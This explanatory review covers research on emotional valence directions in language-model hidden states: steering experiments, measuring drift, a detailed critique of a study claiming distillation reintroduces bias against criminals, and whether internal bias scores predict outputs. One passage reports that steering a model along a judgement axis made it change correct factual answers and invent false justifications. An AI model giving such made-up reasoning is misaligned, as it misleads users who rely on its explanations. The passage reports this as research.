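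Chance would produce only about two significant layers in Gemma and four in LLaMA, so the agreement is real. However, more than half of LLaMA's layers don't show it. Choi and Weber mapped only the comments whose emotion the models named correctly, which were 14% to 21% of the total. These were the clearest cases, and the hidden states for more ambiguous text may be less orderly.

Choi and Weber's maps were V-shaped, with neutral emotions near the point and pleasant and unpleasant ones along the two arms. Psychologists find a similar shape in people's ratings, because strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, tend to be more arousing. A straight valence axis is therefore an approximation, but Choi and Weber judged the curvature mild enough for it to work.

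For ordinary words, asking the model for a rating is more accurate than measuring its hidden states. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports that direct ratings from its three models correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the projections in Llama-3.1-8B. An axis is more useful for measuring associations with groups of people, because developers train models to answer politely about them.

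### Transfer to new text

Because an axis built from stories might work only on stories, Sofroniew and colleagues also checked their vectors on other documents and on prompts that describe an emotional situation, such as the death of a dog, without naming the emotion. In one pair of prompts, a user has taken the painkiller Tylenol, feels great and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the projection onto the "terrified" vector in the later layers. The prompts differed by only one digit, so the vector cannot simply respond to frightening words.

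In another failed attempt, they trained a classifier to detect what a speaker feels even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues written for the same purpose, it picked the right emotion out of 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. An axis that works on held-out passages from its own dataset may therefore still fail on news reports about refugees.

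In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested whether three small models respond to valence or only to topic. The test used 100 sets of three prompts, with good news, bad news and a neutral statement on the same subject. In one set, the prompts described getting into a PhD programme, being rejected and receiving an email about it. Venkatesh scored each model's next-word predictions by comparing the average log probability of up to ten pleasant words, such as "congratulations", with that of up to six others, such as "noted". In 69% to 85% of the sets, the good news scored higher than the neutral prompt and the bad news scored lower.

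Venkatesh compared these rates with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. Two random signs would give this combination only 25% of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would rarely give it, because its score would move in the same direction for both kinds of news. The test is therefore stronger evidence against topic detection than the paper suggests, but a model could still pass it by reacting to single words such as "rejected".

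### Steering

An axis can match people's ratings even if the model makes no use of it. To test whether the model does, researchers add the axis to its hidden states while it runs and see what changes. This is called steering:

h ← h + αv

Here h is a hidden state and α sets the strength and direction of the push.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steered Llama-3.1-8B on 130 prompts, most of them emotionally neutral, and had another model rate the valence of the answers from 1 to 5. From a baseline of 3.05, the average rose by 0.75 at the strongest pleasant setting and fell by 0.73 at the strongest unpleasant one. Both settings also made the writing more arousing, by 0.49 and 0.22 respectively, perhaps because joyful and annoyed texts tend to be more eventful than neutral ones.

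Venkatesh built a direction from the difference between good-news prompts and neutral prompts, then added it to the last token of 50 other neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book.

| Model | Score rose when adding the direction | Average rise | Score fell when subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% of prompts | 4.43 | 70% of prompts |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3.07 | 82% |
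| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 1.13 | 84% |

A rise of 1.13 in the score makes the pleasant words about three times as likely relative to the comparison words, and a rise of 4.43 makes them about 84 times as likely. The comparison words are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Most of these are not unpleasant, so a fall in the score may mean only that the model's reply becomes more neutral.

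Venkatesh also replaced the hidden states of a neutral prompt, one layer at a time, with those from good or bad news to find which layers most affect the score. The effect peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the models for good news, but at 14% to 27% for bad news. If this is right, pleasantness and unpleasantness may not be two ends of one axis in these models.

The peak layers for bad news may be wrong. The paper defines the peak as the maximum effect on the score, but bad news should lower the score. If the calculation looked for the largest increase, it would have picked the layers where bad news had the least effect. This could also explain why the direction for bad news steered poorly, with a reversed effect in Llama and a weak one in both Qwen models.

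The clearest evidence of a change in tone comes from human ratings, although it is one-sided. Choi and Weber asked LLaMA-3-70B to write single sentences while steering it towards joy or anger. Three people rated 80 of the sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which emotion had been used. The average valence was 7.29 for joy and 1.08 for anger, but the joyful sentences scored 8.45 for coherence and the angry ones only 2.43. About half the words in the angry sentences were not recognisable English, and about 40% of the rest were swear words. This shows that the direction can make the model produce unpleasant text, but gives little evidence that it controls the tone of normal writing. The experiment also had no unsteered sentences for comparison.

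Steering changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These changes would move an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Berg and Kaiser found that steering can also affect a model's later choices after the steering has stopped. Models can therefore use valence information in their hidden states, but these experiments changed those states in a much more targeted way than a single group term would.

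### What else the axis can carry

An axis can pass all these tests and still measure more than valence, possibly including agreement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The first principal component of its hidden states just before the answer separated support from opposition. They called this component the Valence-Assent Axis because positions on it correlated at 0.964 with positions on an axis for the valence of words and at 0.995 with positions on an axis for the truth of simple statements about the alphabet.

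These correlations probably overstate the similarity. If true and false statements form two separate clusters, any two axes that separate them will correlate strongly. Steering is better evidence. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model along the axis, it changed its answers to factual questions and made up reasons for the new answers. To justify putting "ice" before "house" in the alphabet, for example, it claimed that "i" comes before "h". All eight models they tested showed the same tendency.

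In each of these tasks, the model was about to give a verdict, so the shared direction may mainly represent the upcoming "yes" or "no". In a study of bias that uses whole sentences, "Refugees are criminals" might score low because the model rejects the claim, and a researcher could mistake the low score for a negative association with refugees.

A valence axis may also partly reflect expected success. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from a user's feedback. They took Qwen3-8B's average hidden state just after the assistant's text satisfied the rule and subtracted its average just before. The resulting axis distinguished the two stages for rules that were not used to build it, with a score above 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Projections onto the axis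 were also higher for correct computer code than for code with errors.

Among real requests to chatbots, "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* had some of the lowest scores on this axis. Neither is especially unpleasant, but both are more open-ended than the highest-scoring requests, many of which asked the model to extract a specific fact in a fixed format. The model did not show this pattern before it was trained as a chatbot.

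A valence axis could easily pick up a model's prediction of how well it will answer a question. One of Berg and Kaiser's pleasant passages describes code that works on the first try, and their unpleasant passages include frustration. A question about a politically sensitive group could then score low because the model predicts that it will have trouble answering well.

It could also score low because the model is close to refusing. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steering towards the unpleasant end raised refusals on one set of requests from 8% to 55%, while steering in random directions changed the rate by at most 3 percentage points. Words that often begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie slightly towards the unpleasant end. But the overlap between valence and refusal is small, since a direction built to detect refusals was almost at right angles to both valence and arousal.

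Valence also overlaps with many other qualities in people's judgements. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared human ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with the vectors Gemma 3 models give words before processing context. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In the human ratings, the main dimension ran from bad and sick to good and healthy, with "fraud" and "thief" near one end and "peace" and "graceful" near the other. The main dimension in the models was also close to bad–good.

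These overlaps affect what a model says. Moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a Gemma model more likely to call winter kind. Such side effects were larger when two scales aligned more closely, and reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. Removing the overlaps has a drawback, because a transformation that did so lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. People themselves make a similar link, tending to see kind things as good. Because the scales overlap, a group's low projection onto the valence axis could come from an association with illness or with cruelty, and separate axes are needed to tell which.

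### Four meanings of a low projection

Even if the axis measures only valence, a term can score lower than a comparable one for at least four reasons:

- People find the thing itself unpleasant.
- The text around it is sad or frightening.
- The speaker dislikes it.
- The model treats it worse.

The text before a word can change the word's projection, even when the word is cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two prompts about a couple's anniversary party, which differed only in whether the couple's life had been "really hard" or "really good" lately. In the later layers, the projection onto "happy" stayed lower after "hard", even on the words about the party, which were the same in both prompts. "Refugee" could likewise score low in an article about a war only because of the sentences before it.

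The model can also attach emotions to people. When a text described two people with different feelings and then mentioned one of them again, the later layers recovered that person's emotion. If a model has learned from many accounts of refugees who were afraid or grieving, its representation of the word "refugee" might carry some of that distress even in a neutral sentence. In this way, even sympathetic reports of harm done to a group could lower the group's score.

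In dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the current speaker's emotions along directions nearly orthogonal to those for the other person's emotions. The vectors from stories mostly matched the speaker directions. An axis made from first-person passages probably does too, so its scores could be misleadingly low or high. A refugee's own account of a shipwreck would score low because the speaker is suffering, while a post celebrating the deportation of refugees might score high because its author is pleased.

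The table shows how the four meanings apply to three terms that could all have the same low projection. The entries are expectations based on how people use the words, not measurements.

| Term | What is unpleasant | Surrounding text | Speaker's attitude | Evidence of worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refugee | War and flight | Often sad or frightening | Ranges from sympathy to hostility | Worse answers or decisions for refugees than for similar applicants |
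| cancer patient | The illness | Often sad | Usually sympathetic | Lower ratings for a job the illness does not affect |
| thief | The person's conduct | Varies, from crime reports to comic films | Usually disapproving | Harsher judgements than the theft justifies |

"Cancer patient" shows most clearly why a low projection is not evidence of prejudice. Its valence is low because cancer is terrible, and a model might respond to a cancer patient with extra kindness. Disapproval is part of the meaning of "thief", so a model that placed it near "nurse" would probably represent the word less accurately. "Refugee" is harder to interpret because a low valence could plausibly reflect either hardship or disapproval.

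A second axis could help separate them. A researcher could write passages about equally unpleasant events, half of them sympathetic to the people involved and half contemptuous, and subtract the average hidden state of the contemptuous passages from that of the sympathetic ones. The two kinds of passage would need to match in topic and in how much suffering they describe. "Cancer patient" should then fall towards the sympathetic end and "thief" towards the contemptuous end. If they do, the position of "refugee" between them would suggest whether the model associates the word more with sympathy or with contempt.

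To find out how the model treats refugees, the researcher would still have to compare its answers or decisions about them with those about non-refugees who are otherwise identical.

### Controls for a sound probe

A gap between two groups on the valence axis means little if other axes give gaps of the same size. The usual control is a set of random directions. In steering experiments, these should have the same length as the valence vector, as Berg and Kaiser's did, because adding a longer vector in any direction has more effect. But random directions are a weak control because they capture very little of any particular property. In LLaMA-3-70B, whose hidden states contain 8,192 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with any given vector.

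Shuffling the labels is a harder test. The researcher repeatedly assigns "pleasant" and "unpleasant" to the passages at random, rebuilds the axis and measures the gap again. An even harder test compares the original gap with the gaps on axes built from unrelated contrasts, such as formal and informal passages. If the groups differ just as much in formality, the gap is not specific to valence.

The axis also has to work on held-out words and passages. These should come from a different source, cover different topics and include moderately pleasant and unpleasant words as well as extreme ones.

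Results from a single layer can be misleading. In Qwen3-8B, the directions Jiang and colleagues found before and after layer 13 were nearly at right angles, so an axis from an early layer would be almost useless in a later one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer that best matched people's ratings of single words was the sixth of 32, much earlier than the middle layer Berg and Kaiser used. A researcher should rebuild the axis at each layer, choose the main layer by how well it matches people's ratings of ordinary words before looking at any groups, and report the neighbouring layers too.

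Finally, the terms should be about equally common, split into the same number of tokens, and appear in identical sentences. "Dental patient" is a better comparison for "cancer patient" than "thief", because it has the same structure and differs mainly in the illness. If no close match exists, the researcher can measure how projections vary with frequency and token count among ordinary words of similar valence, and check whether the group term scores lower than expected from its frequency and token count.

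## Whether a neutral term has moved toward "criminal"

Drift is a change in the position of the same term between two measurements. The measurements may come from two models, such as one before and one after extra training, or from one model under two conditions, such as with and without an added instruction:

drift(w) = second score of w − first score of w

A negative value means that the term w has become less pleasant. Comparing a term with itself avoids one problem with comparing "refugee" and "thief", because the hardship that "refugee" implies is the same in both measurements and can't explain a change in its score. But the two scores have to be on the same scale, or the apparent drift may come from how the researcher measured it.

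### What a fair comparison needs

Two models don't share a vector space, so a researcher has to build a separate valence axis in each one from the same seed words. The projections will then differ in scale, because some models have longer vectors than others. The neutral point can also differ, since a projection of zero need not be neutral. To correct for both, the researcher can project a broad set of ordinary words in each model and rescale:

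standardised score = (term's projection − average projection of neutral words) / standard deviation of ordinary words' projections

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of neutral words | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Standard deviation of ordinary words | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "scientist", raw projection | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| "criminal", raw projection | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| "scientist", standardised | 0.4 | 0.4 |
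| "criminal", standardised | −2.0 | −2.0 |

"Scientist" and "criminal" each have the same standardised score in both models, so neither term has moved relative to other words. On the raw projections, "scientist" has fallen below zero and its distance from "criminal" has halved, from 2.4 to 1.2, but only because model B has a smaller scale and a lower neutral point. Someone who saw only the raw projections might wrongly conclude that model B had come to associate scientists with crime.

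Fitting each model's projections to human ratings, as Erk and Apidianaki did, can serve the same purpose. Drift is then measured in rating points.

A researcher comparing one model under two conditions can use the same axis for both. The scale can still change, because the added text alters the hidden states of every word after it. The ordinary words therefore also need to be measured under both conditions.

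A drift score also needs an error bar, since it depends on the seed words. One way to get one is to resample them:

1. Draw 25 words at random from the pleasant list, allowing repeats, and 25 from the unpleasant list.
2. Build the axis in both models from those words.
3. Compute the term's standardised drift.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

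If "scientist" drifts by −0.3 and the range runs from −0.7 to 0.1, a different choice of seed words could plausibly remove or reverse the drift. The researcher should also choose the terms in advance, because among twenty neutral terms that start near zero, a few will probably cross it in any comparison, and reporting only those would be misleading.

To show that a term has moved toward "criminal", a researcher needs a separate crime axis with valence removed. A fall on the valence axis, even if well measured, shows only that the term has become less pleasant.

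### Six models and fifty dilemmas

*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti et al., 2026) reported that neutral terms lie closer to "Criminal" in models that have undergone reasoning distillation, in which a smaller model learns from worked solutions that a larger one has written. The larger model here was DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

The researchers first gave several chatbots a series of trolley problems, in which someone must choose who lives and who dies, with added details about age, race, wealth and historical injustice. They recorded how often each chatbot's response was "biased". For Gemini 1.5, the rate reached 72.7% when the dilemmas mentioned wealth and poverty. This rate seems to reflect how readily a chatbot points out bias, since in one example Gemini answered that favouring people without disabilities would be a clear bias.

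For the second half, they examined the hidden states of six open models on 50 dilemmas about criminals. They describe the two halves as confirming each other, but the chatbots in the first half were different models.

In the printed example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it will kill either two criminals or two women. The model has to complete a sentence about whom the car should save, with the criminals as Choice 0 and the women as Choice 1. The other prompts replace the women with other groups. The table gives the average probability of the "Criminal" option and the effect of removing the most influential attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.

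| Model | Type | Probability of "Criminal" | Change after removing the top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 4B | small | 100.0% | 0.0030 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | small | 87.3% | 0.0177 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | instruction-tuned | 16.4% | 0.0158 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction-tuned | 0.8% | 0.0023 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled | 95.7% (normalised) | 0.0038 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | distilled | 58.6% (normalised) | 0.0135 |

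Aggarwal and colleagues call this a U-curve of bias. They interpret it to mean that small models are biased against criminals, that larger instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) are not, and that distillation brings the bias back.

### Saving criminals or sacrificing them

The printed example does not support that reading. If the question is whom to save, the distilled Qwen model's 95.7% probability for "Criminal" means it would nearly always save the criminals, while the instruction-tuned Llama model, at 0.8%, would favour the other group.

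The paper's own definition supports the same reading. It says a model has criminal bias if it "consistently selects the non-criminal group", because the model is then treating the "criminal" label as grounds for letting people die. By this definition, the two instruction-tuned models are the biased ones, and distillation reduced the bias. But the results table treats a high probability for "Criminal" as the prejudiced choice, which would make sense only if the prompts had asked whom to sacrifice. The researchers call the printed prompt representative, so the direction of the main result is in doubt.

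The order of the options may also explain much of the pattern. To normalise the distilled models' results, the researchers used this formula:

P(Criminal) = P("0") / (P("0") + P("1"))

The formula works only if the criminals are Choice 0 in every prompt. A model that tends to answer "0" whatever the choices are would then appear strongly biased about criminals.

Two details suggest that the small Qwen model chose "Criminal" because it preferred the digit, not because of an association with criminals. The first comes from the logit lens, a technique that converts the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. "Criminal" was already ahead at layer 0, where the last token has had little or no chance to take in the rest of the prompt. The second is that the model gave "Criminal" a probability of 100% in all 50 dilemmas.

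The distilled Qwen model was nearly as uniform. Its effect size against an even chance was 19.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points across the prompts, so its results hardly depended on which other group was named. A very strong response to the word "criminals" could produce this, but so could a general tendency to answer "0".

Models are sensitive to small changes in dilemmas of this kind. *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* found that added context often shifted models' choices in trolley-style dilemmas, even when the context was only superficially relevant. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* recommends that tests of moral bias include matched pairs of prompts that push the model in opposite directions.

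A similar design would solve both problems here. Each dilemma could appear in four versions, with the criminals listed first or second and the model asked whom to save or whom to sacrifice. A bias against criminals would make the model's answer change whenever the order or the question alone changed, whereas a bias toward answering "0" would produce the same answer in all four versions.

### Probabilities that are not comparable

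The results for the distilled models are also on a different scale from the rest. For the other four models, the researchers report the probability of "0" among all possible next tokens. For the distilled models, they divide that probability by the combined probability of "0" and "1", because those models gave both digits very low probabilities.

Normalising can change a figure considerably. If a model gives "0" a probability of 0.6% and "1" a probability of 0.4%, the normalised figure for "0" is 60%, although the model would write something else 99% of the time. The 58.6% for the distilled Llama model therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.8% for the instruction-tuned one. Aggarwal and colleagues state that the instruction-tuned models chose the other group, so normalising wouldn't reverse their preference, but it could change its size considerably. Reporting both normalised and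 unnormalised figures for all six models would make the comparison fair.

One of the effect sizes is also impossible as described. The instruction-tuned Llama model has an average probability of 0.8% and an effect size of −0.84 against chance. If chance is 50%, the standard deviation would have to be about 59 percentage points. Probabilities that average 0.8% can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the researchers must have calculated the effect size in some other way.

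The distilled models' low probabilities for the digits are unsurprising, because the prompt asks for reasoning before a choice and these models were trained to reason before they answer. A digit's probability at the start of the response may therefore be a poor guide to the choice the model would make after reasoning.

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* gives an idea of how much this can matter. <br>

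This 2025 paper tested the same distilled Qwen model on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. People normally use the model with its reasoning switched on. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 26.1% and its bias score rose from 6.6 to 13.1.

### Layers and attention heads

The researchers propose that instruction-tuned models produce a biased signal in their middle layers and suppress it later, and that distillation weakens the suppression. Their layer-by-layer results fit this explanation poorly. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probability of "Criminal" never fell and ended at its peak of 16.4%, so the other option must have overtaken it by rising faster.

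The distilled Llama model is supposed to have lost its suppression, but its normalised probability still fell from a peak of 99.8% in layer 11 to 58.6% at the end. Aggarwal and colleagues also write that distilled models commit to "Criminal" earlier than their counterparts. This holds for Llama (layer 4 versus layer 8) but not for Qwen (layer 13 versus layer 10).

Removing attention heads one at a time is a better test of cause because it measures the result of changing the model. Removing the most influential head changed the probability of "Criminal" by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. In the distilled Qwen model, the change was 0.4 points from a starting value of 95.7%. No single tested head explains the choices, though many heads together might.

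The study reports an effect size of 7.55 for the top head in the distilled Llama model, nearly three times the largest in the instruction-tuned one. As with the WEAT, the large effect size reflects a consistent change rather than a large one. The probability changed by only 1.35 points, but by almost the same amount in every prompt.

When processing "Criminal", the influential heads in the distilled Qwen model made words such as "dirty", "punishable" and "worthless" more likely, whereas those in the instruction-tuned models promoted neutral or incoherent words. "Punishable" is a reasonable association for a criminal, but "worthless" is a judgement. This is some evidence of a harsher association in the distilled model, although a few striking words from a few heads are not enough to establish how strong it is.

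### "Scientist" and "Citizen"

The claim about drift is based on a separate measurement, in which Aggarwal and colleagues built a valence axis in each model from lists of positive and negative words, then projected terms for different kinds of people onto it. They gave unpleasant terms positive scores, so the signs are reversed here to make positive scores mean pleasant.

"Criminal" was the least pleasant term in all six models. In both the Llama and Qwen families, neutral terms were closer to it in the distilled model than in the instruction-tuned one. In the distilled Qwen model, "Scientist" and "Citizen" fell below zero, as did "Criminal". The researchers call this semantic compression and suggest that it makes a biased choice easier to trigger.

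A change in scale and zero point could produce the same result, as it did for models A and B. In the Llama family, neutral and pleasant terms moved closer to zero, which would happen if all the projections in the distilled model were smaller. A smaller scale can't move a term across zero, so the Qwen result must also involve a shift in the neutral point or a real change in the terms. Checking whether words such as "chair" and "table" moved down by the same amount would distinguish between these two explanations.

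The projections also have no error bars, so it is unclear whether "Scientist" and "Citizen" would still cross zero with slightly different word lists. A term that starts just above zero needs only a very small change to cross it.

A fall on the valence axis does not by itself show that "scientist" has moved toward "criminal", because a move toward "grief" or "toothache" could have produced the same fall.

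### The wrong starting models

Aggarwal and colleagues compared the distilled models with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and attributed the differences to distillation. A more basic problem with this before-and-after reading is that DeepSeek started from other models, which its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists for each distilled model.

| Distilled model | "Before" model in the comparison | Actual starting model |
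|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B |

Meta's instruction-tuned model and DeepSeek's distilled Llama model both started from Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained only to predict text. The distilled model never had Meta's later training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so distillation can't have undone that training. If the two models differ, Meta's training may have changed the associations while DeepSeek's left them roughly as they were.

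The Qwen comparison is even less direct, because DeepSeek started from a version specialised for mathematics. That specialisation could have moved "Scientist" before distillation. It might also explain why terms crossed zero in the Qwen family but not in the Llama family, though testing this would require measuring the starting model.

DeepSeek's training could also have affected these associations. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training used about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them mathematics and code and 22% general material such as writing and role-play. Such material seems unlikely to teach a model that scientists are criminals, but heavy training on any narrow subject can change the scale and position of a model's vectors. DeepSeek also says on the models' download page that it slightly changed their tokenizers, which split text into tokens, so a researcher should check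 that each term has the same tokens in both models.

A proper test would be easy to run, because all the starting models are public. A researcher could project the same terms in Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version and its distilled version. If "Citizen" has the same standardised score in the first and third but a higher one in the second, instruction tuning made the term more pleasant and distillation didn't change it. DeepSeek also distilled a larger model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Comparing those two models would show directly whether distillation weakens the effect of instruction tuning.

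Aggarwal and colleagues call their patterns suggestive because they used only 50 prompts, and they note that a choice between two options leaves out much of what affects bias in practice. They tested only two families of models, and they accept that their methods give a partial view of what happens inside the models. They also write that the valence results do not isolate a cause in training. In the abstract, however, they say they discovered that distillation reintroduces biases that larger models had learned to avoid. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion, though it doesn't show that distillation is harmless either.

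### Asking a model to reconsider

ReBias-Lens, a method from June 2026, avoids the problem of mismatched starting points by measuring drift within one model. It projects the word "person" before and after the model is asked to reconsider its answer. It uses the twelve pairs of descriptions from the study by Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues and builds the valence axis in the same way. One request was to make sure the answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. Another was to remove the bias and answer again.

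The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two measures calculated for each model were the spread of the projections across all the descriptions and the standardised difference between the two sides of each pair, which works like the effect size d.

After the request, the spread fell by 73% to 88% on average, depending on the model, but the standardised difference shrank in only 53% of cases in Llama 3.1 and 70% in Qwen 2.5, with the other two models in between. Random changes would have shrunk about half of the differences, so the result for Llama 3.1 is barely better than chance. In every model, the difference grew for some pairs.

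A change of scale can produce the first result without the second. In this invented example, the spread falls by 80% in both "after" columns.

| | Before | After, everything shrinks equally | After, the gap shrinks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection with the first description | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Average projection with the second description | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Raw gap | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
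| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standardised difference | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

When everything shrinks by the same proportion, the two groups stay as cleanly separated as before. In the last column, the raw gap has fallen by 70%, but the standardised difference has grown because the rest of the variation fell even more. This could explain some of the increases in the study. A larger standardised difference therefore doesn't prove that the model's association became stronger in absolute terms. The groups also don't necessarily become more alike, relative to everything else, when the spread shrinks.

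The longer prompt is one plausible cause of the smaller scale. When every prompt contains the same extra instruction, the description has less influence on the vector for "person". The vectors from different prompts therefore become more alike, whether or not the instruction is about bias.

Replacing the request to avoid stereotypes with an equally long request to check the spelling would test this. If the spread fell by the same amount, the reduction would not depend on mentioning stereotypes. The pairs with the insults "stupid" and "ignorant" provide another check, because those words should still make "person" less pleasant in a model that has only become fairer. If their raw gaps fell as much as the gap for sexual orientation, the model was probably responding less to descriptions of every kind.

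The developers also switched off individual layers near the point where the spread began to fall. The spread stayed close to its usual values, and they concluded that the effect is distributed across the network. A longer prompt would also act through many layers, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The models' answers also changed, which a change of scale alone would not explain. Among the cases where Llama 3 had first chosen a particular non-neutral option, 86.5% of answers to descriptions that included "heterosexual" moved to the neutral option after the request, compared with 48.1% for "homosexual". Height started with a larger imbalance between its two groups (247 answers, compared with 81 for sexual orientation), yet answers about both tall and short people moved readily to the neutral option. The request therefore made the model's answers more neutral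 overall but helped one group much less than another, a difference that the fall in the spread would not have shown.

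## Whether association scores predict biased output

An internal measure of bias, such as a WEAT effect size or a projection onto a valence axis, comes from a model's vectors. An output measure comes from what the model writes or decides, for instance how often it rejects applicants from each group. Internal measures are quick to compute and need no test questions, but they can stand in for output measures only if the two are related. They could be related in three ways:

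- Models with wider association gaps might treat groups more unequally than models with narrower gaps do.
- Within one model, groups with lower scores might get worse treatment than groups with higher scores.
- When a model's scores change, its output might change in the same direction.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose two models screen loan applications, and both place group B below group A on the valence axis. The numbers are invented.

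| | Valence gap (A − B) | Approval gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 10 percentage points |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 4 percentage points |
| Model 2 after retraining | 0.1 | 4 percentage points |

Within each model, the lower-scoring group gets fewer approvals. Between the models, the relationship is reversed, since model 2 has the wider valence gap but the narrower approval gap. Retraining model 2 nearly closes its valence gap without changing its decisions. Researchers who each tested one of these three relationships could therefore correctly report a link, a reversed link and no link, respectively.

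Most of the research concerns gender, social status or toxicity, so it is only indirect evidence about valence.

### Early negative results

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether output changes when a score does. They trained static embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made the vectors more or less biased by either deleting up to 5% of the training text or moving the finished vectors of selected words closer together or further apart. Deleting stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", weakened an association, and deleting those that went against the stereotype strengthened it. After each change, the researchers ran the WEAT again, trained a new system on the vectors and compared its errors for different groups. Some systems worked out which person a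 pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

Across 32 combinations of WEAT test, task, algorithm and type of error, no correlation held consistently. The link was clearest in the pronoun task, which had moderate positive correlations for word2vec but none for fastText. This task also matched the WEAT tests most closely, since both were about occupations. In English hate speech detection, one measure of unequal errors correlated positively with WEAT scores when the researchers adjusted the trained vectors and negatively when they edited the training text.

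Only the Spanish test of bias against migrants used pleasant and unpleasant words, and it showed no consistent correlation either. This result is weak evidence because the test used first names associated with lower social class to represent migrants, and names are rare in tweets, where people mostly use account handles.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models. One of their internal measures was CEAT, the version of the WEAT that draws many random contexts for each word, which they used with pleasant and unpleasant seed words. Their output measures included false alarms by toxicity detectors on text mentioning each group, and the toxicity and sentiment of text that the models wrote about each group. They checked whether models whose CEAT scores varied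 more between groups also had output scores that varied more between groups.

The 12 correlations between CEAT and these output measures ranged from −0.42 to 0.67. Only the highest, for race and the sentiment of generated text, is large enough to be statistically significant with so few models. Replacing the seed words with toxic and non-toxic ones raised the correlation with toxicity in text about gender from 0.21 to 0.91, but lowered the correlation with sentiment from −0.03 to −0.46. For race, the correlation with toxicity stayed at 0.41. An internal measure may therefore predict bias better when its seed words match the type of output being tested, although 0.91 is the highest of many correlations and may be partly due to chance.

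The design measures variation between groups without identifying which groups do badly, so a model whose vectors disfavour Muslims and whose text disfavours Christians would count as consistent. The output measures were also unstable. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its text more random, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. An unreliable output measure lowers the correlation with any internal measure, even a good one.

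Internal measures also often disagree with one another. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared measures for models such as BERT and found that many were incompatible and depended heavily on the templates, seed words and choice of vector. If two internal measures rank the same models in unrelated ways, they can't both predict the same output well. Delobelle and colleagues recommended testing models on the tasks people use them for and avoiding measures based on vectors.

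Later researchers have given reasons not to apply these findings to current models. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, point out that the strongest negative results came from static embeddings. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the early studies tested models that had been further trained on a task, whereas people now mostly prompt models without changing them. Further training can add new biases or stop a model from using an association.

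Neither reply fully answers Cao and colleagues, who included text that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generated without further training. A better reason to discount their result is that CEAT barely works on GPT-2. In Guo and Caliskan's own results for that model, it scored weapons as more pleasant than musical instruments. Eight of the twelve models that generated text for the comparison were versions of GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, so the internal measure may have failed in many of them.

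### Chilean surnames

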